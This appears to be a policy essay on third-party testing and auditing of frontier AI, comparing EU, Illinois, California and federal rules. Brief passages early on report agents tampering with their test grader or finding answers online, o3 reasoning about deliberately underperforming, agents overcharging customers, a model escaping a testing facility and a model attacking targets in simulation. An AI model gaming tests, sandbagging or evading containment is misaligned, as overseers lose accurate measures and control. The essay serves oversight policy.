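An agent's test score may be too high. In cybersecurity tests, some agents found the answers in blog posts, and others changed the software that marked them. The score may also be too low. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures, and a scoring bug in one METR test lowered a Claude model's result by 16%. Finally, an agent may reach the right result in a dangerous or costly way. In customer-service tests, some agents charged or refunded customers more than twice the correct amount.

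A model's reasoning can show whether a wrong answer was deliberate. During one test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly on purpose, because it might face a penalty for doing too well. A tester who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model was bad at physics.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined a test called τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. One of its measures is how often an agent completes a task in all five attempts. They found that faulty or ambiguous tasks had made the agents look nearly 50% less capable on this measure than they were. They also found failures that the score had not revealed and that would probably have been very serious with real customers.

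Better tests would prevent some of these errors, but designers can't foresee every shortcut. The main practical problem with logs is their length, so testers increasingly use AI to search them, though it can miss things or raise false alarms. For a rare and serious action, such as deleting a customer's database, Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the search to miss as little as possible, since a person can easily check a small number of alarms. They also argue that reading logs is a good use of a small budget because it costs much less than running more tests. But testers can read logs properly only if the developer gives them the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

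### Secure places to work

Developers have a good reason to worry about giving outsiders deep access. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen. The testers' systems would become a target too.

Other industries have ways to handle this. When one company considers buying another, a small team may read the confidential files in a closed room and then stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. AI auditors could work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers that it supplies. But the developer might see which tests they run and could later train a model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want facilities that protect the developer's secrets from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer.

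Special hardware may eventually let outside testers evaluate a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI by running the evaluation in a protected part of a computer chip. As of January 2026, the system had worked only on small models that were not in commercial use.

A testing facility also has to contain the model, which UK AISI's facility failed to do in July 2026. If there were a published security standard for testers, outsiders could check whether a developer that refused access over containment concerns had a valid reason.

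### Legal protection for researchers

Most outside researchers have no testing agreement with the developer. They open an ordinary account and try to make the model misbehave, which may break the terms of service. A safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith from both account bans and lawsuits.

In 2024 researchers examined the rules and practices of seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none gave outside testers comprehensive protection (Stanford HAI, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, 2025). The terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, did not allow researchers to bypass the models' restrictions to look for threats to national security. Companies had also suspended researchers who reported flaws. Many of the leading companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In March 2024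 more than 350 researchers and campaigners signed an open letter asking for safe harbours.

The study is good evidence that the rules exposed researchers to bans and lawsuits, but it did not measure how much research this prevented. At the Stanford HAI workshop that October, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of abandoned research would help the case for reform. He also pointed out that legal protections for people who test software security don't clearly cover people who test models for bias or discrimination, so a civil-society group could face more legal risk than a professional hacker.

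Progress since then seems to have been greater for official testers than for everyone else. UK AISI, CAISI and METR have worked with developers under agreements that permit their testing. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still asking policymakers and developers to create safe harbours, which suggests the problem remained. The seven companies may have improved their terms since 2024, and repeating the study would show whether they have.

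The new state laws mostly protect people other than independent researchers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois requires large developers to let their staff report concerns anonymously. California's AB 1405 protects auditors' employees who report wrongdoing. The state's SB 813 sets up a scheme for approved auditors but includes no safe harbour for researchers who test a model without the developer's permission.

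Developers can reasonably object that a criminal caught misusing a model might claim to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established good practice, and would leave them responsible for any harm they cause. A developer could require researchers to report a flaw privately, avoid other customers' data and wait a fixed period before publishing. These conditions would place little burden on honest researchers.

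### The right to publish

A tester that has everything else it needs can still do little for the public if the developer controls the report. Brundage and colleagues think the developer should have a chance to correct factual errors and protect its secrets, but should not influence the conclusions. They propose giving the full report to the developer's board, and in some cases to a regulator, and a shorter version to the public.

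The developer's review should have a deadline, because a long delay can be as useful to the developer as a veto. If OpenAI took six months to check a report on GPT-6 Astra for trade secrets, customers would have moved to a newer model before they read it. The report should also state what kind of material the developer removed and why. Under SB 813, an approved auditor that redacts its annual report must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This rule covers the auditor's report on its own methods, not its findings about a developer, but a testing contract could include a similar requirement.

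Public testers need this right in law as well, because ministers or officials can otherwise silence them.

### Laws and promises on outside testing

The main laws and proposals differ greatly in what they would make a developer do.

| Measure | Who is tested | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the results | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models | The European Commission | The Commission; no general duty to publish | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
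| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | The developer | State officials; the public gets a summary | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones |
| California SB 813, scheme due by January 2028 | Companies that volunteer | The company | The company; the state gets reports on auditors' methods | No automatic penalty, but the audit can be evidence in court |
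| California AB 1405, from January 2029 | Companies that have an audit covered by the law | The company, from registered auditors | The audited company | No penalty for the company; auditors who break the rules can lose their registration |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed | Each company | Its board | Nothing legally enforceable |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Apparently the developer, from licensed auditors | Unclear for audits | No duty to follow the auditor's recommendations |

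The EU has the strongest testing powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model when a company's documents don't show whether it has complied, or to investigate a serious risk to the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also fine a company that refuses, a power UK AISI lacks.

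But the AI Act does not require the Commission to test each model before release. The Commission might begin testing only after a problem appears, for example when the Act's scientific panel sends it a warning. Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge how willing it will be to use them against a large American company.

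#### Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and checks compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. That is much better access than most outside testers get now.

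The auditor's main task is to check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily, even if its model was more dangerous than a competitor's. An annual audit also does not give anyone time to test each new model before its release, and a developer may release several in a year.

Under the independence rules described in McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

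The developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists the state's emergency management agency and attorney general as recipients of the report. It also lists the fines, which are tiny for a company that might be worth $2 trillion. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity or the attorney general's attention.

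#### California

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Under one of them, SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. Companies do not have to use one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If a company does and someone later sues it over harm from its AI, a court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive.

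An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given companies much more reason to take part. Courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. This would have made certificates very valuable and given developers a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. Without this presumption, the public keeps its full right to sue, but a developer with something to hide can decline an audit.

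The state agency must also set up working groups to help identify standards. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency only has to consult consumer and civil-society groups "as appropriate". The engineers know things that officials need to learn, and including competitors makes it harder for one company to dominate. But the public's representatives may be absent while companies take part in the early stage, which one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees considered the most important.

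AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only people on a public register will be able to sell or carry out the audits it covers. An auditor must not have interests that would compromise its independence, and anyone can report misconduct to the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill would at first have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law stops them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore start work for the company soon afterwards, and might hope for such a job while writing the report.

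#### Federal proposals

The draft Great American AI Act would require large frontier developers to hire auditors licensed by the US testing centre. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that audits would be twice a year, which would suit fast-changing models better than the annual audits in Illinois. But Transformer notes that developers could ignore their auditors' recommendations.

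The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. If Congress passed it in 2027 in that form, it would probably prevent the first Illinois audits. Opposition to this provision left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the outgoing Congress, so Illinois has the only audit requirement for frontier developers that is now law in the United States.

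The White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

### Private auditors or a state tester?

Legislators who want outside testing have two main choices. They can license private auditors, as the draft federal bill would, or give a public institute the job and the power to do it.

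Private auditors could grow faster. Developers can easily afford a $500,000 audit, and a firm can pay salaries that a government department can't match. The US centre's entire $10 million would buy only 16 to 33 first-level audits, or at most ten second-level ones. Brundage and colleagues favour a mixture of commercial and non-profit auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone would be expert or fast enough. It would also be harder for a president to silence a dozen private firms than one small office in the Commerce Department.

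A state tester doesn't need a developer's fees, can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and can warn a security agency immediately. UK AISI saw GPT-6 Astra attack outside targets in a simulation that an auditor checking whether OpenAI had followed its own policy might never have run.

Private auditors and state institutes also fail in different ways, since an auditor may be too lenient with a client and an institute may stay silent under political pressure. Licensing makes auditors less lenient only if the licensing body checks the quality of their audits as well as their qualifications, since Gujarat's auditors were lenient even though they were certified.

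Supporters of private auditing accept that somebody must supervise the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that safety claims would no longer depend on tests run by developers or by vendors the developers had picked.

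Private auditors seem better suited to the slow work of checking records, security and compliance across a whole company, and a state tester to testing AI systems' most dangerous abilities before release. The state tester could also recheck a random sample of the private auditors' tests, as in Gujarat, for far less than it would cost to test everything itself. Both would need a legal right of access, because otherwise a developer could refuse the tester it feared most.

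A good first step would be for Illinois to have a public body assign each developer a qualified auditor at random. The state could keep its audit requirement, and developers could still pay for the audits. The legislature has until January 2028, when the first audits are due, to make this change.
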